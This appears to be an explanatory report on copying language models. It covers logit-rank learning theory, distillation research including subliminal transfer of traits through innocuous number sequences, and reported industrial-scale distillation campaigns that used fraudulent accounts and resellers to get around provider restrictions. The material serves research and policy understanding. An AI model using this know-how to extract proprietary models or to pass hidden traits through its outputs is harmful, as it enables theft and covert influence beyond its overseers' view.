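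However, real language models are not close to low rank in this sense. Two different openings usually have almost no likely continuations in common, so their rows cannot be combinations of one another. *Sequences of Logits Reveal the Low Rank Structure of Language Models* (Golowich, Liu and Shetty, 2025) therefore uses logits instead of probabilities. Its table also has a row for each opening, but each column pairs a continuation with a possible next token. The entry is that token's logit after the opening and the continuation, minus the average logit over all tokens. A model has logit rank r if no table of this kind has rank above r. A narrow last layer does not guarantee a low logit rank, because it restricts how the logits of different tokens are related, whereas a low logit rank restricts how different openings are related across all their continuations.

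Golowich and colleagues measured such tables for five open models with about 1 to 7 billion parameters, using up to 10,000 openings and as many continuations. The singular values declined steadily without reaching zero. The i-th value was roughly proportional to i^(−α), with α slightly above 1/2 for most tables. When α is above 1/2, each level of accuracy needs only a fixed rank, however large the table becomes, whereas below 1/2 the rank needed for high accuracy grows in proportion to the table. α was about 0.54 for OLMo-7b but about 0.37 for OLMo-1b before any training, so the structure seems to come from training.

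They also used this structure to generate text. They expressed a target opening as a combination of unrelated openings, then wrote a continuation by combining the model's logits for the unrelated ones. On OLMo-1b, the results were closer to the model's own predictions than an earlier training checkpoint's predictions were, even when the unrelated openings were random tokens. But they had to query the model about the target opening to find the combination, so a customer using this method would still have to query the model about each new opening.

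A model has logit rank at most r exactly when a simple recurrent program that stores r numbers can reproduce it. The program computes the logits as a linear function of these numbers and, after each token, multiplies them by a matrix that depends on the token and its position.

Even with r = 2, such a program can contain a secret that is hard to learn from random samples. Suppose it outputs 100 random bits followed by one more bit, which is usually 1 if a secret set of positions contains an odd number of 1s and usually 0 otherwise. Because the last bit is sometimes wrong, nobody knows an efficient way to find the set from samples when the text is long. With query access, the customer can find it in 101 queries by submitting 100 bits, then changing each bit in turn and checking which changes swap the logits for the last bit.

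Golowich, Liu and Shetty (2025), in *Provably Learning from Modern Language Models via Low Logit Rank*, proved that logit queries are enough for every model of low logit rank, and for models that are close enough to it. The customer may submit any sequence of tokens and receives all the logits for the next one. The algorithm works roughly as follows:

1. Choose openings that can represent other openings on a small set of test continuations.
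2. Use them to predict the logits for new texts sampled from the model, and compare the predictions with the model's answers.
3. If a prediction fails, add the continuation that exposed the failure to the test set and start again.
4. Once the predictions pass, keep the stored openings and logits as the copy. It can now generate text without further queries.

The process ends because each failure reveals a direction that the earlier tests had missed. In a space of r dimensions, this can happen only about r times per position in the text, up to logarithmic factors. Golowich and colleagues ran a simplified version on TinyStories-8M, an 8-million-parameter model that writes children's stories. Their copy had rank 4,000 and produced readable but odd sentences, including one about a baby bear who "still soundly looked down the newspaper".

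The theorem is consistent with the earlier hardness results. If a language model with low logit rank computed a pseudorandom function in its answers, this algorithm would learn the function efficiently. A secure pseudorandom function can't be learned efficiently, so a model that computes one must have a high logit rank.

### From the theorem to a frontier model

Golowich and colleagues describe their result as the first complete learning guarantee for a plausible model of modern language models, but it is still very far from a practical way to copy a language model.

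First, real models are not close enough to low logit rank. The theorem requires the average error of a rank-r approximation to be below about r^(−9.5), but on OLMo2-1b the error fell only as r^(−0.1). Ignoring constants, the error at r = 100 would be about 0.6, while the theorem requires less than 10^(−19). At the observed rate, halving the error requires a rank about 1,000 times larger. Golowich and colleagues do not know whether a better algorithm could remove the dependence on rank.

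The number of queries is another obstacle. Even for a model that almost exactly fits a low logit rank r, the proven upper bound on queries grows as T^13 · r^4 · V/ε^4, where V is the vocabulary size. With T = 1,000, r = 1,000, V = 100,000 and ε = 0.1, that is 10^60 queries before constants and logarithmic factors. A practical method might need far fewer, but the experiments don't show that one exists for large models. Most of the experiments used openings of at most 200 characters, while frontier models work with very long documents.

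The customer also needs unusually detailed access. If a service returns only sampled text, the customer must estimate the logits by repeating queries. Golowich and colleagues give a bound on the number of repetitions that grows with e^(2λ), where λ is the largest distance between any logit and the average. For λ = 10, V = 100,000 and an accuracy of 0.1, the bound is about 5 × 10^15 samples for a single prompt, ignoring constants and logarithmic factors. Sampling at a very high temperature would greatly reduce this number, if the service allowed it. Nobody knows whether an efficient algorithm can learn all models of low logit rank from ordinary samples.

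Finally, the theorem guarantees a copy that is accurate on typical text, but not on every prompt. If difficult mathematics problems make up one text in a million, a copy with ε = 0.01 could get all of them wrong. Copying a frontier model's rarest abilities would require either a much smaller ε or a method that concentrates on the relevant prompts.

### How much text would the weights take?

The amount of information in each token limits how quickly any method could recover a model's weights from its text. A trillion weights stored at 8 bits each take up 8 × 10^12 bits, so they have 2^(8 × 10^12) possible settings. Carlini and colleagues put GPT-4's vocabulary at about 100,000 tokens, so each sampled token carries at most log₂(100,000) ≈ 17 bits.

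After n tokens, the customer has seen one of at most 100,000^n possible transcripts. Each transcript can lead to only one final guess, so the customer cannot reliably distinguish more than 100,000^n settings. To identify arbitrary weights, n must therefore be at least

8 × 10^12 / 17 ≈ 5 × 10^11,

or about 500 billion tokens. Choosing the prompts cleverly doesn't help, because the customer already knows the prompts and learns only from the replies.

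The real number of tokens would be much higher, since most tokens in ordinary text are fairly predictable. At one bit per token, the customer would need 8 trillion tokens. But the bound is not a security guarantee like a cipher's. At an illustrative price of $10 per million tokens, 500 billion tokens would cost $5 million, which a large company could afford. The obstacle is that nobody knows how to compute the weights from the text.

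The bound also depends on the type of output. Suppose the model has a hidden dimension of 10,000 and the service returns all the logits. Once the customer knows the last layer, each reply can reveal at most the hidden state, which is 160,000 bits at 16 bits per number. The minimum number of queries then falls to about 50 million. The bound gives much weaker protection in this case, although the customer would still have to compute the earlier layers' weights.

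The calculation assumes that the weights could be anything, but trained weights result from a training program, a dataset and some random choices. Someone who knew all of these exactly, and could repeat the arithmetic exactly, could rebuild the weights without querying the model. Partial knowledge of them narrows the possibilities, but nobody has a practical way to use it to recover the weights.

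Capability reconstruction avoids the bound in a different way. An enormous number of settings perform the same tasks about as well, so the copier doesn't need to identify one setting out of 2^(8 × 10^12). The copier can also start from an openly available model that already knows the language and many of the relevant facts, and use the answers only to supply what is missing. Suppose changes to 10 million 16-bit numbers would give the open model the desired ability. These changes hold 160 million bits, so by the same count they require at least about 10 million tokens, 50,000 times fewer than the full weights. Training on that minimum number of tokens might not find the right changes.

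## How much capability passes to a student trained on outputs?

A student trained on a stronger model's outputs can gain a lot of capability on a task if it already has most of the knowledge the task needs, and much less if it does not. A thousand examples can be enough to draw out an ability the student nearly has. The student can learn knowledge it lacks only if the copier's queries cover it, and even then a small student may not be able to absorb it.

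### What the student learns from

In its standard form, distillation uses the teacher's probabilities. The student computes its own probabilities for the same next token, and training lowers the loss

L = −T² Σ p(i) log q(i),

where p(i) and q(i) are the teacher's and the student's probabilities for token i, both softened with temperature T. The loss is lowest when the two sets of probabilities match. Hinton, Vinyals and Dean explain the factor T² in *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network* (2015). Softening shrinks the training signal by about 1/T², so without the factor a change of temperature would upset the balance between this loss and a second one based on the correct labels.

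For the photograph of the dog, the teacher's probabilities were 84.4% for dog, 11.4% for cat and 4.2% for fox. Suppose one student gives dog 80%, cat 15% and fox 5%, and another gives dog 80%, cat 5% and fox 15%. If the copier trains on the label "dog" alone, both students have a loss of 0.22. With the teacher's probabilities and T = 1, the losses are 0.53 and 0.61, so training also corrects the second student's probabilities for cat and fox.

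Most language model services return only text, so the copier trains the student to give a high probability to each token of the teacher's answers. *SODA* (2026) calls this the dominant approach for proprietary models such as GPT-5 and Claude. If the teacher samples at its normal temperature, this loss, averaged over infinitely many samples, equals the loss above with T = 1, because each token appears in proportion to its probability. But the copier usually sees only one sampled token at each point in an answer, which is a very noisy substitute for the full list of probabilities.

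Both methods train the student on the teacher's text or other fixed text, but in use the student must continue its own text, including its mistakes. On-policy distillation, as in *On-Policy Distillation of Language Models* (2023), addresses this by having the student write an answer and comparing its probabilities with the teacher's at every token. Someone copying a model through an API could do this only if the API returned probabilities for text they supplied.

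Researchers have found substitutes that need only text. *Revisiting On-policy Adversarial Black-Box Distillation* (2026) describes OVD, a method that repeatedly asks the teacher to score the student's attempts in words. Chi, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Black-Box On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models*, avoid these extra queries with a method called GAD. They train a second model, the critic, to distinguish the teacher's answers from the student's, and reward the student for answers that the critic classifies as the teacher's. Yuan, Li and Gonzalez (2026), in *D-Skill*, compare the teacher's and student's attempts at the same tasks and, instead of training the student, write the lessons into a document that it reads before each new task.

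| Method | What the API must provide |
|---|---|
| Matching probabilities on fixed text | Probabilities for many possible tokens at every position |
| Training on the teacher's answers | Text |
| On-policy distillation | Probabilities at every position of the student's own answers, throughout training |
| Scores in words (OVD) | Text, with new queries throughout training |
| Critic (GAD) | Text, which the copier can reuse |
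| Written lessons (D-Skill) | Text of the teacher's attempts |

### Style without knowledge

In early 2023 several groups reported that small open models had nearly caught up with ChatGPT after training on its answers. Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues tested this claim in *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* (2023). They gathered about 50,000 conversations users had shared online and about 37,000 other ChatGPT answers, then trained models with 1.5 to 13 billion parameters on up to 150 million tokens. About 70 crowd workers compared these models' answers with ChatGPT's on 255 new prompts, without knowing which model had written which, and rated about 70% of the best imitator's answers as equal or better.

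The same models did no better than their base models (the models before this extra training) on tests of general knowledge, factual questions and programming, and sometimes did worse. More imitation data didn't help, but a larger base model did. Gudibande and colleagues concluded that the imitators had picked up ChatGPT's confident, well-organised style and that the raters had missed the factual errors. In one example, an imitator explained an algorithm in the same layout as ChatGPT, but the explanation was completely wrong.

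Narrow imitation worked much better. Gudibande and colleagues took ten question-and-answer pairs from the Natural Questions dataset and had ChatGPT write about 6,000 more like them. Training on these brought the student's accuracy on Natural Questions close to ChatGPT's. The researchers took this as evidence that imitation works where the data cover the task. But 6,000 examples can't have contained most of the facts in the test, so part of the gain probably came from teaching the student to use facts it already had.

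The raters' mistake is also a reason to be cautious about newer results. Chi and colleagues report that a 14-billion-parameter student trained with GAD became comparable to its teacher, GPT-5-Chat, on a set of ordinary user requests. Another language model, GPT-4o, judged the responses, and a good score from such a judge does not show that the student matches GPT-5-Chat in knowledge.

### Reasoning traces from a stronger model

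Distillation looked much more effective in two experiments from January 2025. Both used reasoning traces, the text a model writes while working towards an answer.

*DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes a model that the Chinese company DeepSeek trained to reason by reinforcement learning. DeepSeek then fine-tuned smaller open models on about 800,000 samples from that model. To see whether a teacher was necessary, the company also trained a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model directly by reinforcement learning for more than 10,000 steps. The table gives the percentage of problems that each model solved on a first attempt. AIME is a competition for strong high-school students, MATH-500 contains competition problems of varying difficulty, and GPQA Diamond has 198 PhD-level science questions.

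| Model | AIME 2024 | MATH-500 | GPQA Diamond |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distilled Qwen, 1.5 billion parameters | 28.9 | 83.9 | 33.8 |
| Distilled Qwen, 7 billion | 55.5 | 92.8 | 49.1 |
| Distilled Qwen, 14 billion | 69.7 | 93.9 | 59.1 |
| Distilled Qwen, 32 billion | 72.6 | 94.3 | 62.1 |
| Qwen, 32 billion, direct reinforcement learning | 47.0 | 91.6 | 55.0 |
| DeepSeek-R1 (teacher) | 79.8 | 97.3 | 71.5 |

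The smallest student came within 14 points of its teacher on MATH-500 but trailed by almost 38 points on GPQA, where guessing among four options would score 25%. GPQA requires specialist knowledge as well as reasoning, so the difference fits what Gudibande and colleagues found, although the two tests also differ in other ways. The student's size was not the only factor that mattered, since a distilled Llama model with 70 billion parameters scored 70.0 on AIME, slightly below the Qwen model with less than half as many.

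Whether distillation beats reinforcement learning depends on the training recipe and on which traces the student sees. DeepSeek's comparison favored distillation, and *Why Distillation can Outperform Zero-RL* (2025) agrees, finding that even a small number of distilled examples can be enough. But *Distillation Defenses Easily Break After Reinforcement Learning* (2026) compared two other models built on the same 32-billion-parameter Qwen base, and the one trained by reinforcement learning had the higher average on three mathematics tests.

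The other experiment used far fewer examples. In *s1*, Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues (2025) collected 59,029 questions and obtained a reasoning trace for each from Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking through its API. They removed questions that were badly formatted or that either of two Qwen models could solve. From the rest they chose 1,000 questions across 50 subjects, favouring those with long traces. Training a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model on this set took 26 minutes on 16 processors.

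The student's score on AIME 2024 rose from 26.7% to 50.0%, and to 56.7% when the researchers made it think for longer by adding the word "Wait" each time it would have stopped. Gemini scored 60.0%. Only 53.6% of the 1,000 solutions the student was trained on were correct, so it seems to have learned how to work through a problem rather than the answers.

Training on all 59,000 examples gave 53.3% but took more than 50 times as much computation as training on the chosen thousand. A thousand examples chosen at random gave 36.7%, and a thousand chosen only for variety gave 26.7%, the same as no training. These scores are rough because the test has just 30 problems, each worth 3.3 points. The 95% confidence interval for the difference between the full set and the chosen thousand was −13 to +20 points. Selecting the thousand did not reduce the number of queries, because the researchers needed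 all the traces to compare their lengths.

### Drawing out an ability or conveying a new one

Muennighoff and colleagues suggest that a thousand examples were enough because Qwen's original training already included a great deal of reasoning, and the traces merely activated its ability to reason. If so, the earlier failure and the later success are compatible. LLaMA lacked much of ChatGPT's knowledge, which a random collection of chats could not supply. Qwen could already solve a quarter of the AIME problems, and it needed a better way of working through problems more than it needed new mathematics.

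In D-Skill, Yuan and colleagues used written lessons to close 75% to 95% of the gap between student and teacher on spreadsheet tasks, tasks in a simulated household and chess puzzles. The student's weights never changed, so any ability it showed that did not come from the lessons must have been in the student already.

One way to test for latent ability is to let a model try each problem many times and count the problems it solves at least once. If training improves the first attempt but doesn't raise this count, it has probably made existing abilities more reliable without adding new ones. *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2025) applied this test to DeepSeek's distilled 7-billion-parameter model. The distilled model stayed clearly ahead of its base model as the number of attempts grew, so DeepSeek's traces had taught it something new. Models trained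 by reinforcement learning did not go beyond what their base models could do.

Kim, Shrestha and colleagues (2025) found in *Reinforcement Learning vs. Distillation* that training on a teacher's traces reliably made students more accurate, but expanded the range of problems they could solve only when the traces also introduced new knowledge. When the traces contained only patterns of reasoning, the students improved on the easier questions and got worse on the hardest ones.

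It is hard to separate knowledge from skill in ordinary language models, because nobody can list everything a model already knows. Tang and Yang (2026), in *On-Policy Distillation Teaches New Skills but Not New Knowledge*, avoided this problem by inventing both. Their "facts" were 25 tables, each assigning a random digit to every pair of digits, so a model could not work out one entry from the others. The "skill" was the order in which to combine the tables. This could be a chain, where each step uses the result of the previous one, or a branching tree, where the model must finish one branch, remember its result while working on another, and then combine the two.

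Every student already knew 20 of the 25 tables and could follow chains. One teacher had also learned the other five tables, and another had learned to follow trees. Tang and Yang distilled each teacher on-policy into four models with 0.6 to 7 billion parameters. They tested the ability to follow trees on shapes that had not appeared in the teacher's training or in the distillation.

| What the teacher had learned | Test | Student's average score | Control with no extra teaching |
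|---|---|---|---|
| Trees | Trees of a new shape | 79.1% | 0.7% |
| Five more tables | Single questions about those tables | 13.1% | 0.03% |

The skill generalised, but the facts mostly did not transfer. The loss function caused this difference. On-policy distillation usually minimises the reverse Kullback–Leibler divergence, Σ q log(q/p), which weights each token by the student's probability q. Training on fixed text usually minimises the forward divergence, Σ p log(p/q), which weights each token by the teacher's probability p.

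Suppose there are two possible digits. The teacher gives the right one a probability p of 99%, and the student, which has never learned this fact, gives it a probability q of 0.1%. For the forward version, the slope of the loss with respect to the right digit's logit is p − q = 0.989 in size. For the reverse version it is 0.011, because the slope is multiplied by q, so training hardly moves the student towards a digit to which it gives almost no probability. When Tang and Yang switched to the forward version, accuracy on the new tables rose from 11% to 54% for a Qwen model and from 33% to 94% for a Gemma model. It made almost no difference whether the student or the teacher had written the training text.

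An API customer who trains on sampled answers is minimizing a noisy version of the forward loss, so text-only access does not prevent the transfer of facts. The students could apply the skill to trees they had never seen, but each random fact has to appear in the answers, so a copier who wants a teacher's general knowledge has to know what to ask.

The same pattern appeared in more natural tasks, with smaller gains. Tang and Yang trained one teacher on 809 facts that became public in 2026 and another on competition mathematics. A 4-billion-parameter student answered 11.3% of the factual questions correctly before on-policy distillation from the first teacher and 9.6% afterward, while the teacher answered 84.6% correctly. Distillation from the second teacher raised the student's mathematics score from 17.4% to 23.9%, about a quarter of the way to the teacher's 43.8%.

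*Knowledge Distillation During Mid-Training Favors Reasoning over Factual Recall* (2026) found that both the forward and the reverse version of the loss, used at an intermediate stage of training, improved reasoning but weakened factual recall. It is also unclear how much of the improvement in reasoning comes from the teacher. Tang and Yang cite Ding and Zhang, who matched the gains of on-policy distillation without a teacher by suppressing tokens to which the student gave a low probability.

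### What a small student can absorb

In *Distillation Scaling Laws*, Busbridge, Shidani and colleagues (2025) measured how a student's performance depends on its size, its teacher and the amount of training text. They trained models with 143 million to 12.6 billion parameters on up to 512 billion tokens, using the teacher's full probabilities. They judged each model by its cross-entropy, a measure of how badly it predicts real text.

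A teacher's size and training affected the student only through the teacher's cross-entropy. Better teachers produced better students up to a point, after which improving the teacher further made the student worse. Researchers call this the capacity gap. Busbridge and colleagues found that the gap depends on how well each model can learn, which is only partly a matter of size. As the teacher improved, its probabilities became harder for the student to match.

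They also compared distillation with ordinary training on text. Distillation was more efficient if the teacher already existed and the student's training budget stayed below a threshold that rose with the student's size. With enough text and computing, ordinary training did at least as well. An API customer meets the first condition, since someone else has paid for the teacher, but rarely gets the teacher's full probabilities.

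A student's capacity also limits what it can learn from traces. *The Distillation Game* (2026) fine-tuned a Llama model with 3 billion parameters on traces from GPT-5.4 mini, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash Preview. The student's score on GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems, rose from 0.8% to between 52% and 55%. On the harder MATH benchmark, it rose from 1.0% to only 12–16%, and training on questions and answers without traces gave 11%. Because the starting scores were so low, some of the gain may come from learning the expected answer format.

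Distillation does not always help a stronger student. *Revisiting the Capacity Gap in Chain-of-Thought Distillation from a Practical Perspective* (2026) points out that many studies compare teachers without checking whether the student was better before distillation. Recent models already reason well, and training them on another model's traces can make them worse. Possible reasons include forgetting, a mismatch in style, and traces of lower quality than the student's earlier training data.

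*Bridging Teacher-Student Capability Gaps with Recurrent Computation* (2026) proposes changing the student instead of the teacher. The student runs some of its layers repeatedly, and this extra computation per token is meant to help it learn from a stronger teacher.

### Can a student pass its teacher?

A student can outperform its teacher on the task the teacher demonstrates. In *On-Policy Distillation of Language Models*, the teacher and student had the same architecture and size, but only the teacher had trained on GSM8K. The teacher solved 20.5% of the test problems, and the student solved 14.4% before on-policy distillation but outperformed the teacher afterward. Busbridge and colleagues, who sometimes used teachers smaller than their students, also found students with a lower cross-entropy than their teachers.

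A student can outperform its teacher because training on many examples averages out the teacher's random-looking mistakes. Hinton and colleagues report that a small model usually can't match its teacher's outputs exactly, and that also training it on the correct labels helps by steering its errors towards the right answer. A copier who can check the teacher's answers can also discard the wrong ones before training.

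In the larger experiments with reasoning traces, the students came close to their teachers on mathematics but did not surpass them. DeepSeek did not apply reinforcement learning to its distilled models, though it expected that doing so would improve them substantially. A copier can do this training without querying the teacher again, and the teacher's ability then no longer limits the student's. However, DeepSeek thinks that going beyond the best existing abilities may require stronger base models and larger-scale reinforcement learning, so a copier who hopes to overtake the provider may have to pay for much the same development as the provider did.

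### Information beyond the meaning of the text

A teacher's outputs can pass on abilities that the training text does not exercise. *Short Data, Long Context* (2026) studies students that trained only on short documents but learned to handle long ones from the probabilities of a teacher that already could. In 2025 Alex Cloud and colleagues discovered a stranger effect they called subliminal learning.

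*Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) describes an experiment in which researchers told a teacher model that it was obsessed with something, such as cats, and then had it continue sequences of numbers such as "845, 778, 982". The resulting data did not mention cats. They fine-tuned a second copy of the same base model on these numbers, and this student sometimes became fond of cats too. The effect appeared in GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 models and a small Qwen model.

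Cloud and colleagues also produced the effect in a small image classifier, in a setup that *Why Ghost Outputs Teach* (2026) analyses. The teacher and student start with identical weights, and both have extra outputs that serve no purpose. The teacher learns to recognise handwritten digits without any training on its extra outputs. The student then learns to match only those extra outputs, on images of random noise. It becomes better at recognising digits without ever seeing a digit or a label.

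Their theorem explains why a shared starting point helps. Suppose teacher and student both start from the same weights, and training changes the teacher's weights by a small amount Δ. On any input, the teacher's outputs then change by about JΔ, where the matrix J records how strongly each output responds to each weight. If the student takes one small training step to reduce its squared distance from those outputs, its weights change by a positive multiple of JᵀJΔ. The student's step and the teacher's change are related by

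Δ · (JᵀJΔ) = |JΔ|² ≥ 0.

The student's step therefore points partly towards the teacher's change on any input where the teacher's outputs changed, and it never points away from that change on any input. If Δ came from a small training step that improved the teacher at recognising digits, a small step by the student will improve the student too, or at least not harm it.

Suppose a model has two weights, multiplies each by its own input, and adds the results. Training has changed the teacher's weights by (2, 1). On the input (1, −1), the teacher's output has risen by 1, so the student moves its weights in the direction (1, −1). The dot product of this direction with (2, 1) is 2 − 1 = 1, which is positive. On the input (−1, 0), the teacher's output has fallen by 2, so the student moves in the direction (2, 0), and the dot product is 4.

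*Quantum Subliminal Learning* (2026) stresses that this argument covers only the first step. The student may no longer follow the teacher after many steps, or if the teacher has moved far from its starting point.

The argument also fails if the student starts from different weights than the teacher. The student's J is then computed at those weights, where the weight in a given position may do an unrelated job. Reordering the neurons of a ReLU network, for example, moves its weights to new positions. The difference between the two models' outputs also includes everything they disagreed on before the teacher learned the trait.

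Experiments mostly support the need for a shared starting point, although weak transfer can occur without one. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) found no transfer of three animal preferences between an OLMo and a Qwen model in either direction. Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, trained thousands of small students on number sequences and compared them with controls whose teachers had no preference. When teacher and student came from the same model, 97% of the students beat every control, and among these the animal's probability typically rose by 35 percentage points. When the two differed in starting weights and order of training data, 19% of the students beat every control, with a typical rise of 0.8 points. Transfer between the Pythia and OLMo families was similarly weak.

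Subliminal learning can pass on abilities as well as preferences. In *Beyond Owls*, Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues (2026) trained a Qwen teacher to count letters in lists of words, then had it answer 11,000 unrelated requests. Training another copy of the base model on those answers raised its letter-counting score from 27.3% to 59.8%, compared with the teacher's 95.2%. A Nemotron student trained on a Qwen teacher's answers scored about the same as its control (9.5% against 9.3%), although direct training on the task raised its score to 80.9%.

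Another test used an ability that no model could have had beforehand, predicting the outputs of a small network with random weights. After training on unrelated text, the student's predictions explained 38% of the variation in those outputs, compared with 92% for its teacher's and 27% for a simple linear formula. To do this, the student needed the teacher's probabilities for its 32 most likely tokens. With sampled text, it learned the format of the answers but nothing measurable about their values. Here too, text alone was enough for the student to gain an ability it already partly had, but it needed more detailed outputs to gain an entirely new one.

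Researchers have not settled how outputs carry the information. *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026) reports earlier evidence that most of it lies in a few "divergence tokens", the rare points where teachers with different traits would choose different tokens. According to *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (2026), shuffling the numbers or paraphrasing the text destroys the signal. But when Tang, Anand and Paulo replaced a teacher's sequences with random numbers that had the same frequencies, their Pythia students still showed 40% to 92% of the original effect.

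A model's answers can contain traces of its weights that no reader would notice, and deleting every mention of a topic does not reliably remove these traces. Unlike a cipher's outputs, which must look random, a language model's number sequences are not designed to, and a student with the right starting weights can learn from the ways they differ from random sequences.

An outsider copying a proprietary model usually lacks the teacher's starting weights. The students based on GPT-4.1 shared a starting point with their teacher only because OpenAI fine-tuned them through its own API, so their weights never left the company's servers. A provider that builds on an openly available model is more exposed to copying, because anyone can download the same starting weights.

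## What is known about large-scale copying of commercial models?

American AI companies and government agencies accuse Chinese developers of collecting answers from commercial models on a large scale and using them to train competing models. Anthropic alone has reported more than 200 million exchanges, each a request and the model's answer. But nobody has published a test of how much this training improved the Chinese models.

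The accusations concern adversarial distillation, which is distillation from a provider's model without permission. Distillation is not illegal in itself (Reuters, *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals*, AsiaOne, 2026), but OpenAI and Anthropic restrict using their models' outputs to train competing models.

### The disclosures of February 2026

The dispute began soon after DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025. That month David Sacks, the White House AI adviser, claimed there was "substantial evidence" that DeepSeek had distilled knowledge from OpenAI's models (Wildeford and Bearman, *China Is Reverse-Engineering America's Best AI Models*). In February 2026 OpenAI told a US House committee that DeepSeek was still trying to "free-ride" on American models and was using "new, obfuscated methods" to get around OpenAI's defences (Bloomberg, in the Taipei Times, 2026).

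Google disclosed a campaign of over 100,000 prompts, apparently an attempt to reproduce Gemini's reasoning in languages other than English. The company said it recognised the campaign in real time and protected the model's internal reasoning.

The most detailed account that month, Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), reported over 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts and attributed them to three Chinese companies.

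| Company | Exchanges | What the company sought, according to Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Reasoning, grades for other answers, and safe replies to politically sensitive questions |
| Moonshot AI | Over 3.4 million | Reasoning and tool use by agents, coding, data analysis, computer use and vision |
| MiniMax | Over 13 million | Coding by agents, and the use and coordination of tools |

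MiniMax made up about four-fifths of the total. DeepSeek, the best known of the three, made up less than 1%.

Anthropic does not sell access to Claude in China, and it says the companies used resellers that spread requests over many fake accounts. It identified the companies "with high confidence" from IP addresses, request metadata and, in some cases, information from other firms. It traced DeepSeek's accounts to particular researchers and matched the timing of the MiniMax campaign to that company's public product plans. When Anthropic released a new model during the campaign, MiniMax redirected almost half its traffic to the new model within 24 hours.

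### Larger numbers and a government advisory

In April 2026 Michael Kratsios, the director of the White House science office, told federal agencies that mostly Chinese actors were using proxy accounts to extract capabilities from American models (Axios, *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets*, 2026). In June Anthropic wrote to US senators accusing Alibaba, which develops the Qwen models, of distilling Claude through nearly 29 million exchanges on nearly 25,000 accounts between April and June (Constantin, *Anthropic accuses Alibaba of running largest distillation campaign against Claude*, 2026).

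By September the numbers were much larger. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) described campaigns by seven Chinese developers since February and gave counts for five of them.

| Company | Period in 2026 | Exchanges | What Anthropic says the company did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | May to July | Over 151 million | Collected written reasoning to train Qwen models, and used Claude in its own AI research |
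| Moonshot AI | May to July | Over 23 million | Passed customers' requests to Claude and saved some of the exchanges for training |
| DeepSeek | 14 days in July | Over 12.1 million | Passed some customers' requests to Claude and collected its reasoning |
| Zhipu | 17 days in June and July | Over 3.4 million | Collected reasoning, then used Claude to clean it and to grade other outputs |
| Xiaomi | 20 days in March and April | Over 400,000 | Replayed its own users' sessions through Claude to create training data |

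The other two were SenseTime and MiniMax. Anthropic says SenseTime bought records of other people's Claude conversations from data vendors. Anthropic believes MiniMax set up a reselling service through a shell company to collect such records.

The count for Alibaba is more than five times the figure in the June letter, although the two periods overlap. The increase could come from later traffic or from accounts that Anthropic linked to Alibaba only after writing the letter.

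Also in September, the US National Security Agency (NSA), the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and the FBI published a joint advisory, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026). The agencies accuse DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI (Zhipu's name outside China) of extracting billions of tokens from Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok models since at least late 2024. They call distillation the core of these companies' strategy rather than a supplement to it, citing the campaigns' scale and sophistication. But scale shows how much effort the companies put into collecting answers, and they may also have put a great deal into other work.

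The agencies add that the Chinese government was likely aware of the campaigns. The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* (2026) notes that this is a weaker claim than saying the government directed them.

### How reliable is the record?

The providers benefit commercially if governments act against their rivals. Anthropic also used its February report to defend US limits on chip exports to China, which it has long supported. It argued that rapid Chinese progress doesn't show the limits have failed, because that progress depends "in significant part" on capabilities extracted from American models. Fortune (2026) reported the complaint alongside Anthropic's own $1.5 billion settlement with authors who accused it of downloading pirated books for training. None of this shows that Anthropic's counts are wrong, but outsiders can't check them without the company's logs.

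Chinese developers' own publications provide some independent support. Reuters reviewed more than 300 Chinese papers, patents, company disclosures and other documents, and AsiaOne gives several examples. In November 2024, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University described turning about 5,000 selected answers from OpenAI's o1 model into 10,750 bilingual training examples for a 72-billion-parameter Qwen model. In April 2025, Alibaba researchers described using GPT-4 and GPT-4o to generate training data for smaller Qwen models. These papers show that some developers train models on the outputs of commercial ones and discuss it openly. They do not confirm the covert campaigns, which Anthropic says were thousands of times larger than the university's project.

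The advisory's account conflicts with the release dates of some models. NSA, CISA and FBI list 12 American models that DeepSeek allegedly distilled "to train their R1 and V3 models", but at least eight of them, including Claude 3.7, Grok 4 and GPT-5, came out after DeepSeek released V3 in December 2024 and R1 in January 2025. DeepSeek updated both of its models during 2025, so the agencies may have meant the newer versions. That still wouldn't explain the inclusion of Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic released at the end of September 2025, because the agencies date the distillation to between late 2024 and mid-2025.

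The list is therefore weak evidence of where the original R1 got its reasoning ability. It does not include OpenAI's o1, the most obvious commercial teacher for a reasoning model at the time.

The entries for Moonshot include gpt-oss-20b, whose weights OpenAI published for anyone to download, so using it would not require covert access. The agencies also write that Moonshot took "significant Claude Fable 5 data" to train its Kimi-K3 model. Anthropic, however, says that only one of its distillation cases involved a model of the Fable or Mythos class, and the attempt on Fable that it describes was by Zhipu, which gave up. The agencies may have had other evidence about Moonshot, but Anthropic's account does not support their claim.

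### The replies from China

When *Nature* published DeepSeek's paper on R1 in September 2025, before most of these accusations, the company denied that R1 had learned by copying reasoning examples from OpenAI's models. But it acknowledged that the web pages in its base model's training data contained answers written by OpenAI's models, so the base model might have learned from them indirectly.

The policy analyst Yusuf Mahmood told a House committee that DeepSeek had created R1 through a distillation attack, and that a DeepSeek paper described using external data to improve the model. That description alone does not contradict DeepSeek's denial, because external data need not come from an American model.

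None of the six companies in the advisory answered requests for comment, according to The Next Web. Chinese foreign ministry spokesperson Mao Ning rejected the advisory as "unfounded accusations and smears" and attributed China's progress to self-reliance. The ministry did not address the allegations about particular companies or the technical account of how they gained access (Stan, 2026, *China rejects the US distillation advisory as unfounded accusations and smears*).

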